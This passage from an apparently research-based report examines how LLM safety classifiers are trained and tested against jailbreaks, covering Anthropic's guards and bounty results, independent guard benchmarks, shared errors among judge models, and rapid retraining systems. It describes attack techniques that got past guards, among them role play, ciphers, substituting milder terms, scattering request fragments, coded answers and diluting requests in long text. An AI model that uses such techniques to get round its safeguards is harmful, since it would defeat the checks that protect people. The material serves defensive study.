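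The held-out part contains 5,681 attempts that use building blocks and transformations not used to disguise the training data. Some are entirely new jailbreaks, and some were designed specifically to get past guards.

The attack success rate fell from 86% for the safety-trained model alone to less than 5% with the guards. Sharma and colleagues describe the attacks as held out but don't say whether the figures cover only the 5,681 held-out attacks or the full set of about 10,000. If they cover the full set, fewer than 500 attacks succeeded with the guards, so the success rate on the held-out attacks would be below 9% even if every success were among them. No single transformation obtained answers to all ten questions, so none was a universal jailbreak.

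These rates come from complete answers, but a user may read something harmful before the output classifier stops an answer. The researchers therefore took each answer that the output classifier had blocked and cut it off where the classifier would have stopped it. Out of 10,000 attempts, 117 had already revealed harmful information by that point.

The test was not fully independent of the guards' development, because the researchers used the same attacks to choose the thresholds. This probably made little difference, since two thresholds can't be fitted closely to thousands of attacks. The researchers also recommend using a composed attack suite to measure progress between versions. But if developers keep choosing the version that does best on a held-out set, that set gradually becomes part of the training process, even though no guard trains on it.

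### Why output classifiers did better on unfamiliar attacks

Anthropic's researchers found that the output classifiers detected more of the held-out attacks than of the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues give two explanations for this other than especially good generalization.

First, the held-out methods are new ways of writing a prompt, and an output classifier never reads the prompt. An attacker might use an elaborate new role play to make the shop's assistant reveal Ana Petrov's address, but the answer could still be an ordinary sentence with a street and a house number. The output classifier has trained on many such sentences, so the attack would be new only to the input classifier.

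Second, the researchers' early experiments suggested that the held-out attacks more often damaged the guarded model's answers. They suspect that these clumsy answers look more suspicious and are easier to flag, which would have made the held-out set easier for the output classifier.

A proper test would leave some forms of answer out of the training data. For instance, the developer could train the output classifier without answers in verse, or without ones that spell out house numbers in words, and then test it on those.

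### Independent tests on new prompts

Developers design their own held-out tests, so independent results are valuable. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested open guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Many of the new prompts present a harmful request as business correspondence or academic research. All nine guards in the published comparison were less accurate on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points.

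These drops partly reflect the mix of prompts. About 62% of the public prompts were harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones, so a guard that never flagged anything would have scored 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. Qwen3Guard had the largest drop, and most of it was not due to the mix. Based on the published totals, its detection of harmful prompts fell from about 90% to an estimated 29% to 36%.

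The labels are also open to dispute. In one of the new prompts, a supplier's employee asks how to get access to the company's supplier database. Young counts this as social engineering, but many guards' rules would allow it. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest drop, but this does not show robustness, because it was right on only 56% of the public prompts and wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless ones in the whole test.

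Young suspects that some guards had trained on the public prompts but acknowledges that the results can't prove it. PolyGuard's training and test data have a documented common source. The guard trained largely on translations of WildGuard's data, and its usual test set also comes from WildGuard's data, according to *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic. A high score on that test therefore shows mainly that PolyGuard can handle prompts like WildGuard's.

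*GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector from the company Protect AI had a perfect F1 score on a benchmark that overlaps with public data and a score of zero on 200 unseen prompts. The paper attributes this to memorisation, but the zero probably came from testing the detector on the wrong task. The detector is designed to find prompt injections, which are instructions planted to hijack a model, while the unseen set tests for harmful requests. Fomin also found that this company's detector caught none of the plainly harmful requests in his collection.

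### Other languages and other rules

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, wrote new test prompts for 13 language settings without translation. They had GPT-5 extract safety rules from 17 regional laws and policy documents, then generated prompts from those rules in the original languages. The simplest prompts openly break a rule or come close to breaking one. In a harder, refined set, the harmful prompts hide the violation in professional or bureaucratic language, and the harmless ones mention dangerous subjects for legitimate reasons.

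PolyGuard's F1 score was 0.89 on its usual test prompts, 0.71 on the simple new ones and 0.34 on the refined ones. The largest Qwen3Guard model scored 0.85, 0.61 and 0.08, and on the refined prompts it caught only 4% of the violations and raised almost no false alarms.

The guards may have failed because they did not recognize violations written in bureaucratic language, or because their own rules allow what these regional rules forbid. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored 0.84 on the refined prompts, but the researchers gave it the relevant rule with each one. This suggests that missing rules explain much of the other guards' drop. However, gpt-oss-safeguard is also a larger model that reasons about the policy, which could also explain its score. Human raters agreed with the benchmark's labels 81.6% of the time, so every score may contain some error.

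Zhao and colleagues also trained their own guard on the generated training half of the benchmark. With the relevant rule in its prompt, the guard scored 0.97 on the simple test prompts and 0.90 on the refined ones. On model answers, which they had kept out of training entirely, it scored only 0.66 and caught 49% of the violations. The prompts and answers were based on the same rules, so a new kind of text was enough to cause a large drop.

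A guard can also fail on a language because it never trained on it. *HaloGuard 1.0* argues that such a guard may be able to reason across languages but has never practised separating safe from unsafe content in the new one. In a test by Joshi and colleagues, Nvidia's English-trained guard averaged 64.2 on multilingual benchmarks, compared with 81.7 for the version trained on plain translations. Nvidia developed both guards, so this test is not independent.

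### Harmful requests in long texts

Most guards are trained on short texts, so long text is another held-out style. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) placed short harmful and harmless examples inside neutral Wikipedia text and varied total length from 256 to 32,768 words. Across 15 guard configurations, the share of harmful examples detected fell by an average of 50 percentage points, while the share of harmless examples correctly allowed barely changed.

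To find the cause, the researchers also filled the long texts with copies of the harmful example. Average detection then fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, compared with 76.0% to 25.1% with the neutral filler. Most of the loss therefore came from diluting the harmful part, not from length. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), which studies guards that read retrieved documents along with a conversation, similarly reports that a single document changed many verdicts and that further documents changed few more.

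Encyclopedia text is a crude substitute for a long conversation, in which the earlier turns usually lead up to the request. Some guards also failed to give readable verdicts. At the longest length, about 40% of WildGuard's outputs were unreadable, and the researchers counted these as wrong. Checking a long text in pieces can recover some of the lost detection. Combined with settings adjusted to the text's length, it raised the average result of six guards by 22%. But splitting the text could separate the parts of a request that an attacker has scattered across it.

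The table compares the drops in the three tests. For Zhao and colleagues, it shows the change from PolyGuard's test prompts to the refined new prompts.

| Guard | Training data | Accuracy, public to new prompts, Young | F1, existing to refined prompts, Zhao and colleagues | Harmful examples detected, 256 to 32,768 words, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Mainly generated | 87.1% to 41.5% | Not tested | 86.4% to 0.1% |
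| ShieldGemma, 9 billion parameters | Mainly generated | 57.5% to 29.7% | Not tested | 41.5% to 0% |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | Mainly generated | 66.2% to 27.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion | Mainly generated, much of it translated | Not tested | 0.89 to 0.34 | 91.9% to 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | Human and generated, shares unclear | 91.0% to 33.8% | 0.85 to 0.08 | 87.9% to 33.5% (strict setting) |
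| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | Largely translated | 64.8% to 24.1% | 0.80 to 0.25 | 78.1% to 16.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | Shares unclear | 51.1% to 24.8% | 0.73 to 0.06 | 66.1% to 14.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | Shares unclear | 60.9% to 51.0% | 0.44 to 0.47 | Not tested |
| Llama Guard 4 | Includes expert-written and translated examples | Not tested | 0.66 to 0.27 | 55.5% to 7.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | Shares unclear | 84.8% to 46.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
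| Granite Guardian 3.2 | Shares unclear | 56.2% to 49.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Shares unclear | Not tested | 0.86 to 0.84 (with the rule supplied) | 83.7% to 68.9% |

The guards trained mainly on generated data got much worse at detection, but so did most of the others. PolyGuard even kept more of its detection in long texts than Qwen3Guard or Llama Guard 3. So these tests give no reason to blame generated data in particular. The guards also differ in size, starting model and rules, and none of the three tests varied the training data alone.

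The small version of Llama Guard 3 appears to hold up well on the refined prompts only because it was already weak. It flagged about 47% of the harmful ones and 45% of the harmless ones, which is little better than guessing.

### Learned intent or familiar relatives

A guard may score well on held-out attack styles because it has learned to recognise what a person wants, however the request is worded, or because those styles are so similar to the training styles that it could rely on their shared features.

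Anthropic's results offer some support for the first explanation. The held-out set included attacks designed against guarded systems, and larger input classifiers had smaller generalization gaps, as one would expect if understanding the request mattered. But all the attacks aimed at the same ten questions, so an input classifier that had learned to recognize those subjects when lightly disguised could have done well without understanding harmful intent more broadly.

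The attacks left out of training may also closely resemble those included in it. According to the paper's list of contributions, two of the researchers developed a single library of jailbreak transformations for both the training data and the tests. The entries left out of training are new to the guard, but they still reflect the same people's ideas about how to disguise a request. The large drops in outsiders' tests are consistent with this, although those tests also changed the rules and the subjects. This similarity probably accounts for a good part of Anthropic's low attack success rate, but nobody has measured how much.

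A developer could test whether the guard recognises intent or relies on resemblance by trying attacks increasingly unlike its training data: first a known cipher with a new key, then a new transformation from a known family, then a family left out entirely, and finally attacks by people who have never seen the list of transformations. If the guard recognises intent, detection should fall only slightly from step to step. A guard that relies on resemblance might detect 97% and 94% of attacks in the first two tests, then 70% and 40% in the last two.

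The developer can also put two different requests into the same held-out style, such as the question about Ana Petrov's address and the question about the green lamp. A guard that flags both is reacting to the style, and one that flags neither probably can't process it. Only a guard that flags the address question and allows the lamp question is responding to the intent.

Sharma and colleagues don't report false positives on harmless requests in the held-out styles. Those figures would be uninformative for ciphers anyway, because the guard should also block the question about the lamp under Anthropic's rule against ciphers.

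## What human attackers found that the generated data had missed

The hardest test of a guard is an attack by people who have never seen its developers' list of disguises for harmful requests. Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack several versions of its classifiers, and these attackers found weaknesses that its generated test attacks had missed.

### The 2025 bounty programme

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack their prototype, nearly all of them from about 800 applicants. The attackers received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to all ten. An estimated 183 people actively took part, each sending at least 15 queries and triggering the guards at least three times. The researchers estimate from usage logs that the attackers spent a total of 4,720 hours, with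 a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Of the 113 reports, the researchers set aside 28 that did not apply, concerned the wrong subject or had a newer version. No method in the other 85 got the model to answer all ten questions with at least half the detail a helpful-only model gives, though nine methods got answers to more than six. When the researchers required the full detail, no method got more than five answers, and the best attacker got six by combining several methods. One attack had seemed to succeed completely, but only because faulty software kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

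This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it could have blocked unfamiliar attacks just because they looked odd. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a guard practical enough for everyday use would perform.

Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much partial answers would help someone who has to complete 50 steps in a row. They assumed that a person succeeds at a step 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. The best attacker got full answers to six of the ten questions, so the average chance per step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Completing all 50 steps is then (0.95/0.77)^50 ≈ 36,000 times less likely than with an unguarded model. The researchers' own simulation gives a median of about 100,000. Both figures are probably too high, because the calculations assume that nobody can ask again after a failed step.

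### Why harmless-looking questions succeeded

The attackers tried many techniques, including role play, encodings, text inside images and gradual conversations, but the most successful reports mostly relied on two simpler ones. Some made a question look harmless by replacing dangerous terms with milder or more general ones. Others got the model to write very long responses, which touched on so many topics that the automatic grader scored the answers highly.

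The grader compared each answer with a list of points that helpful-only answers usually cover. In one published example, a helpful-only answer covered 10 of 12 points and a general account of laboratory methods covered five. Sharma and colleagues read general answers like this and judged them much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggested. They concluded that the attackers had mainly beaten the grader rather than the guards.

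Suppose a grader for the shop gives points for mentioning a district, a courier's route and a delivery time. An attacker could ask how couriers plan an afternoon in the north of the city, which the guard's rule allows, and get half the points without learning where Ana Petrov lives.

Generated data probably contains few attacks of this kind. A transformation is supposed to keep a request's meaning, and the overlap filter for machine-written attacks discards any whose answer covers too little of the forbidden material. Neither process is designed to weaken a request just enough to get past the guard, as the human attackers did. Adding these requests to the training data as harmful examples could make the guard flag ordinary questions about couriers.

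None of the successful reports used the well-known universal jailbreaks that leave the harmful purpose visible, such as filling a long prompt with examples of a model complying. Those jailbreaks work on models without guards, so the prototype seems to have handled familiar attacks well, although its strict thresholds must have helped.

### The public demonstration

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's announcement reports that 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. Another was borderline because the attacker had to supply parts of the last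 answer.

Besides ciphers and encodings, attackers succeeded with role play (often set up in the system prompt), harmless substitutes for dangerous words, and prompt injection. The developers had already covered most of these strategies in the guards' training data or instructions, so the attackers had mostly found new variants of known strategies. Checking only whether each strategy appeared in the training data would have missed these variants.

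The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the answer out to know. Anthropic also left the guards unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them.

### Requests in pieces and answers in code

Cunningham and colleagues later found two classes of attack against the pair of input and output guards. In the first, fragments of a request are scattered across a harmless text. In the second, the answer is disguised, and some of these answers are unreadable without the prompt.

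An output classifier can't learn to recognise an answer whose meaning depends on the prompt, however much training data it gets. Suppose the shop's assistant answers "number 12, Tulip" in 1,000 training conversations. The answer is a coded address in ten of them and an item in a seed catalogue in the other 990. The output classifier receives the same text every time, so it minimises its training error by scoring them all at 0.01. With ten times as many conversations in the same proportions, the best score is still 0.01. A guard that also receives the prompt can tell the coded conversations from the others.

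Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* attributes part of the weakness to reading prompts and answers separately. The exchange classifier first checks the prompt alone, then checks each new batch of answer tokens together with the prompt. It was the input classifier in a new position, with no special training, so the older system's main fault on coded answers was that its output guard could not see the prompt.

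The scattered requests differ because the input classifier had always received every fragment in the prompt but failed to recognise what the fragments meant together. The exchange classifier often relies on the guarded model to start reassembling the request before it can catch such attacks. A larger guard, or one trained on more scattered requests, might have caught them from the prompt alone.

The comparison between the two systems doesn't isolate the effect of checking prompt and answer together, because the exchange classifier also used a more capable model. It was based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is larger than the model behind the older output classifier. A cleaner test would have the same model check the same answers with and without their prompts.

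### Counts from four systems

Cunningham and colleagues next added a classifier that used less compute to screen all traffic before the exchange classifier. In the production system, they replaced this first stage with an activation probe. They compared the systems by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, which are methods that get answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

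| System | Guarded model | High-risk findings | Queries | Findings per million queries | 95% interval | Compute, relative to the pair | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output guards | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
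| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The intervals come from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often a rare event happens over many attempts. If the expected number of findings is *μ*, the probability of exactly *k* is e^(−*μ*)*μ*^*k*/*k*!. The lower limit is the *μ* that gives a 2.5% probability of a count at least as high as the observed one, and the upper limit is the *μ* that gives a 2.5% probability of a count no higher than the observed one. For the production system's single finding, the equations are 1 − e^(−*μ*) = 0.025 and e^(−*μ*)(1 + *μ*) = 0.025, which give 0.025 and 5.57. Dividing by 0.198 million queries gives 0.1 and 28.1 findings per million.

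All four intervals overlap, so the counts don't establish a ranking. If the production system were as weak as the older pair, there would still be about a 15% chance that it accounted for no more than one of their 14 combined findings. For the exchange classifier, the same calculation gives 25%. The researchers would need about 7.5 million queries against each system to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 8.8 per million from one of 5.1.

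Pooling the data gives slightly stronger evidence. The three systems that read answers together with prompts had 8 findings in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair. If the true rates were equal, a split at least this favourable to the newer design would occur by chance between 4% and 5% of the time. The newer design is probably better, but these counts don't show which version of it is best.

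Even these calculations understate the uncertainty, because they treat the findings as independent. An attacker who discovers one weakness may report several methods that exploit it. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the contests for the last two systems, replacing four of the eight questions, raising the maximum reward to $35,000 and giving attackers sample questions with the grading criteria.

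Discovery times are just as uncertain. Attackers reported working an average of 27 hours to find each of the four methods that got answers to all eight questions, with at least half the detail, against the older pair. One method did so against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. The only high-risk finding against the production system took 30 of about 1,736 hours of attacks and did not get answers to all eight questions.

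No participant in the two-stage system's bounty programme found a method that made the model answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. Participants had sent that system almost three times as many queries as the production system later received. Anthropic's statement in January 2026 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the production system was therefore weak evidence that none existed.

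The savings in compute are much better established. The production system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. For traffic that the probe passes on, the final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the exchange classifier at 0.45.

Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% for the original guards to 0.05%. But the 0.38% is an increase in refusals, which Anthropic's announcement describes as not statistically significant. In the later study, the original guards refused 0.073% of real traffic, and the drop from that rate is about 32%. The production system refused slightly more than the two systems before it.

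### How blind spots pass from generator to guard

A generator may never write a kind of attack because users invented the technique after its training ended, or because the attack needs a medium the generator doesn't produce, such as the text inside images that some bounty participants tried. A generator that could write the attack may refuse to, or may rarely do so because it keeps reusing a few phrasings. A judge model can also discard or mislabel the examples that do get written.

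These losses multiply. Suppose a generator makes 100,000 attempts to write attacks and uses a particular style once in every 1,000. That would give 100 examples, but the generator refuses half the time, which leaves 50. If the judge recognises only one in five of these as harmful, ten reach the training set with the right label. If the pipeline keeps the other 40 and labels them harmless, the guard learns to let attacks in that style through.

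Refusals can also concentrate on particular subjects. In the public demonstration, the grader, a version of Claude, refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall but 10% of those for one question. According to Anthropic's announcement, rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of all submissions, so the refusals hardly affected the contest. But if a judge that refused in the same pattern checked training data, the guard's training set would lose far more examples on one subject than on the others.

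### Errors that models share

A second model catches the generator's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on large sets of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

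Choosing models from different companies reduced the problem only a little. Being from the same company raised two models' agreement by about two percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and seven on the larger one. The more accurate two models were, the more often they made the same mistake, even when they came from different companies.

The 60% figure doesn't apply directly to guards, because most training labels have only two values. If two models both mislabel an example as harmless, they have made the same mistake. For a guard's training data, the important measure is how often both models are wrong about the same example.

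Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that applies here. With two possible labels and no probabilities, it reduces to *κ* = (*o* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), where *o* is the share of examples on which both models are right or both are wrong, and *e* is the share expected if their errors were independent. *κ* is 0 when *o* equals *e*, and 1 when the models are wrong on exactly the same examples.

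Suppose a generator writes 10,000 examples for the shop's guard and mislabels 1,000 of them. A judge that is also right 90% of the time checks the labels, and the pipeline keeps the examples where its label matches the generator's.

| | Independent errors (*κ* = 0) | Shared errors (*κ* ≈ 0.56) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 8,100 | 8,600 |
| Both wrong | 100 | 600 |
| Examples kept | 8,200 | 9,200 |
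| Wrong labels among those kept | 1.2% | 6.5% |

When both models make the same errors, the pipeline keeps more examples, so the data looks better to a developer who checks only the agreement rate. But the data contains six times as many wrong labels, probably concentrated in the disguises that both models have trouble detecting.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark the answers of 39 others and found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This held for every judge even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. A Qwen judge, for example, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of those from a larger, more accurate Llama model. A developer who uses one family of models to both write and check the data may get the same bias.

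In a comparison of 130 models, the researchers also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. But capable models make fewer mistakes, which limits how many they can share. If two judges are each right 99% of the time, they can both be wrong on at most 1% of the examples. However, that 1% may include the attacks that get past the guard.

In a further experiment, a model learned more from another model's labels when the two made different mistakes. This result may not carry over to guards, because the labels came from a weaker model, whereas guards usually learn from a stronger one.

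Voting among judges has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question on a legal test wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, on average. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%. Weaker models among the 15 probably also lowered the vote's accuracy, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

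All three studies used questions with fixed answers, and none tested a guard or a jailbreak. Their results make it likely that judges share blind spots, but don't show how many attacks a guard would miss as a result. The closest evidence on guards is Anthropic's finding that two separate guards ranked attacks more alike than a guard and a probe did. But those two guards had similar training data, so their agreement may come from the data as well as from the models.

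### Low variety in generated text

Evidence on variety is more mixed. Kim and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues, who found that code written by a language model varies less than the code it was trained on. Changing the sampling settings or the prompt did not solve this, and training on human feedback made it worse. They also cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that different models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do.

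In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a prominent claim that language models' open-ended writing is strikingly uniform. They argue that much of the measured similarity arises because all the texts answer the same prompt. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this, but changing the prompt reliably produced more varied text. They leave open whether the broader claim is true.

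For guards, this suggests that repeated phrasing is the easiest of these faults to fix. Developers can ask for particular topics, tones and formats, as HaloGuard's developers do, and count how many examples of each they get. Generators trained by reinforcement learning need a different remedy because they tend to repeat a few successful attacks. *Active Attacks* (2025) lists several, including extra rewards for new kinds of prompt. All of these methods make the generator draw more evenly on what it can already write. They don't supply techniques that were absent from its training, and varied wording can make a dataset look broader than it is.

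### Human examples, more generators and real traffic

The best evidence is for training on examples from people. Removing real conversations, which made up only about 2% of WildGuard's training data, lowered the guard's score on real users' prompts by ten points. That experiment covered general harms, and nobody has published a similar one for weapons. Cunningham and colleagues apparently trained on exchanges from some human attackers, since they excluded those people's attacks from their test of the probe, but they don't report how much it helped.

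Attacks from a bounty programme also need careful labelling. Many of the best reports in 2025 succeeded because the grader was too generous, and a developer who labels all of them harmful would pass the grader's mistakes on to the guard. The expert attacks on the two-stage system would probably make better examples, because they obtained the forbidden answers. But there are few of them, so a generator would have to write variations, as developers do when they patch a guard after an attack.

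The evidence for using several generators is weaker. SingGuard-NSFA's developers used 74 generators but never measured how much the variety helped, and the studies of shared errors suggest that it would help less than the number implies. Suppose 100 attack styles exist, 20 of them newer than any generator's training data, and each generator independently covers half of the other 80. One generator covers 40 styles, two cover 60 and five cover about 78. No number of generators covers more than 80, and coverage grows more slowly if they tend to leave out the same styles.

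Real traffic can contain those 20 missing styles because attackers use them. In OpenAI's 2022 experiments, labelled traffic improved the classifiers far more than curated synthetic examples did. Cunningham and colleagues mention data that better represents real traffic only as a possible future improvement to Anthropic's system.

Attacks that the guard misses are hard to find. If a developer collects only the conversations that the guard flags, the only attacks in the new training set will be ones it already catches. Reviewing whole accounts can uncover the others, since attackers usually fail many times before they succeed. Suppose an attacker makes 200 attempts and the guard catches 95% of them. The account then has 190 flags, while an ordinary user with a flag rate of 0.05% would have about 0.1 over the same number of queries. A reviewer who reads the rest of the attacker's conversations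 will find the ten attacks that the guard missed. This works less well against someone who spreads the attempts over many accounts or develops the attack on another model first, and it requires people or other models to read users' conversations.

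## Retraining the guard when a new attack appears

Once a reviewer has found an attack that the guard missed, the developer can retrain the guard to catch it. Until the new version is running, anyone who knows the attack can keep using it. A guard can catch far fewer harmful prompts when they use a new attack. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard caught 72% of plainly worded harmful prompts, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of prompts disguised with three kinds of jailbreak that it had not been trained on.

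### Where the time goes

Suppose people discover that the shop's assistant reveals customers' addresses when the request is written as a crossword clue.

| Stage | What happens at the shop | Does generated data save time? |
|---|---|---|
| Used | Someone gets Ana Petrov's address with a clue | No |
| Noticed | A reviewer finds the conversation | No |
| Described | Staff write down how the attack works and which clues are harmless | A little, since a model can help with the draft |
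| Multiplied | A generator writes thousands of harmful and harmless clues | Yes, most of all |
| Trained on | The guard trains on the new and old data | Hardly |
| Checked | Staff test the new version on old and new attacks | Partly, but the tests also need real examples |
| Deployed | The shop approves and installs the new version | No |

Faster retraining matters most when someone notices the attack early. According to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, the security company Sangfor used to need 40 to 90 hours to retrain its guard by hand and now usually needs 16. Cutting retraining from 90 hours to 16 reduces the total exposure by 65% (from 114 hours to 40) if someone notices the attack after one day, but by only 13% (from 570 hours to 496) if it goes unnoticed for 20 days.

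Noticing a new attack is hard to automate. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports that a fixed classifier eventually becomes ineffective as attacks change. Continuous retraining copes with gradual change, but would do poorly if an entirely new technique suddenly appeared. The researchers therefore add active monitoring, which looks for attempts to get around a model's safety rules, an aim all jailbreaks share. In their experiments, active monitoring was less accurate on familiar attacks than the continuously retrained classifier.

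Claude's assessments of its own conversations could also give early warning of new attacks. Business Today reports that these assessments have run on much of Claude's traffic since June, but Anthropic acknowledges that they may miss people who deliberately try to get past its safeguards.

### Rapid Response: many examples from one

Peng and colleagues' *Rapid Response* was the first test of how well a developer can defend a model by generating many more attacks like the few already observed. They chose six types of jailbreak, including ciphers, conversations that escalate gradually, and requests nested inside another task. For each type they made a familiar version, which the defender sees, and a variation, which appears only in the test. The cipher attack, for instance, used two encodings in the familiar version and a third in the variation. The training and test sets also used different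 harmful requests.

In the main experiment, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model summarised how one example of each type of attack worked, then made 1,000 attempts to imitate it. The researchers call this proliferation. It is meant to produce attacks close to a known one, while automated red teaming is meant to find new ones.

They then compared five ways of using the results:

- fine-tuning the guard, Llama Guard 2, on the attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts
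- having a model write text-matching patterns that block the attacks
- training a simple classifier on embeddings of the prompts
- putting the five most similar known attacks into the guard's own prompt as examples
- adding a model-written reminder of safety principles to each user's prompt.

Fine-tuning worked best. With one example of each attack type, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the familiar versions and by 93.6% on variations, averaged over three guarded models. An attack that used to work half the time would work about 0.2% of the time in its familiar version and 3.2% of the time as a variation. Text-matching patterns also did well on familiar attacks, cutting the success rate more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effectiveness on variations than fine-tuning did.

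Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. This test was fairly easy because the harmless training prompts also came from WildChat. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning probably adapted the guard to that collection.

The generator also made mistakes that could cause false alarms elsewhere. When asked for an attack seeking bomb instructions, it once wrote a request for help building an emergency warning device. The researchers say many examples were unfaithful. They apparently kept every example, since their training sets contained about 1,000 attacks per type, the same as the number of attempts.

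The experiment starts after someone has noticed the attack and assumes that the developer can identify harmful answers after sending them. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend rapid response mainly where a single failure does little harm, or where an attacker needs a long series of answers. If one answer could cause a disaster, a patch the next day would be too late. They also warn that attackers who know how a developer generates additional examples might design attacks that exploit the method.

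### A guard that Sangfor keeps updating

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, published in August 2026, gives the fullest account of such updates in a working product. It describes SESG, a system that has been Sangfor's main method of updating its 1.7-billion-parameter guard since April. People confirm each new threat, models do most of the work that follows, and people take over if the system fails twice.

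One trigger for an update is a new jailbreak technique. Sangfor's security staff collect these from customers, their own attack exercises, research papers and security forums. Another is a harmful subject that the guard has never covered, such as helping people gamble. Customers report most of these, but SESG also searches traffic for them. It converts each conversation *x* into an embedding and computes

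*s*(*x*) = (1/10) Σ (1 − cos(*x*, *x*ᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the ten most similar training examples *x*ᵢ, and cos measures how similar two embeddings are. The system keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training examples do when compared with one another. It then groups similar conversations and sends a group to the staff only if it has at least 30 members.

The grouping is necessary because about 1% of ordinary traffic, or 10,000 conversations in every million, would exceed the threshold even if it resembled the training data perfectly. But with grouping, a harmful subject that comes up only 20 times would never reach the staff.

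For each confirmed threat, the staff write a description and supply at least 30 examples. If the threat is a new technique, a model derives rewriting rules from the examples, such as how to turn modern Chinese into classical Chinese. SESG applies these rules to plain requests from a pool of more than 50,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless ones.

The harmless requests therefore appear in the same new form as the harmful ones. Between 20% and 30% of them must also be hard negatives. In one role-play example, a Roman fire chief orders people out of a burning bathhouse. If the threat is a new subject, all the harmless examples are hard negatives, such as a question about how banks detect illegal money flows.

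Sangfor's researchers generate the conversations with three models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1, because a single model gives less variety and refuses too many of the requests. Each update produces about 4,000 examples, half of them harmful.

A checking model then compares each label with the staff's description of the boundary. The current guard classifies each remaining example eight times. SESG keeps every example that the guard gets wrong at least once or classifies with an average confidence of 0.8 or less, plus some easy ones. This leaves 50% to 70% of the batch.

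SESG trains a fresh guard from the base model on these examples and everything it kept from earlier updates. The F1 score (multiplied by 100) determines the next step:

- Below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new data.
- At 95 or above, with no earlier threat down by more than 5 points, it releases the guard.
- Otherwise, it adds a stage of reinforcement learning and tests the guard again.

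An update takes about 16 hours, with about two for staff work, five for generation, three for checking and six for training. Two of the six published updates also needed the extra stage, which adds eight hours and brings the total to about 24. Neither total includes the time before the staff learn of the threat.

The table shows F1 scores on the six published threats, in the order Sangfor dealt with them. The last two columns give scores for the best of eight fixed open guards and for AdaptiveGuard, an earlier method that retrains a guard when prompts look unusual.

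| New threat | Original guard | After its own update | After all six updates | Best fixed guard | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 93.4 | 93.6 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 27.1 | 18.8 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 88.8 | 70.1 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 84.2 | 86.4 |
| Role play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 86.6 | 94.5 |
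| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 78.4 | 92.5 |

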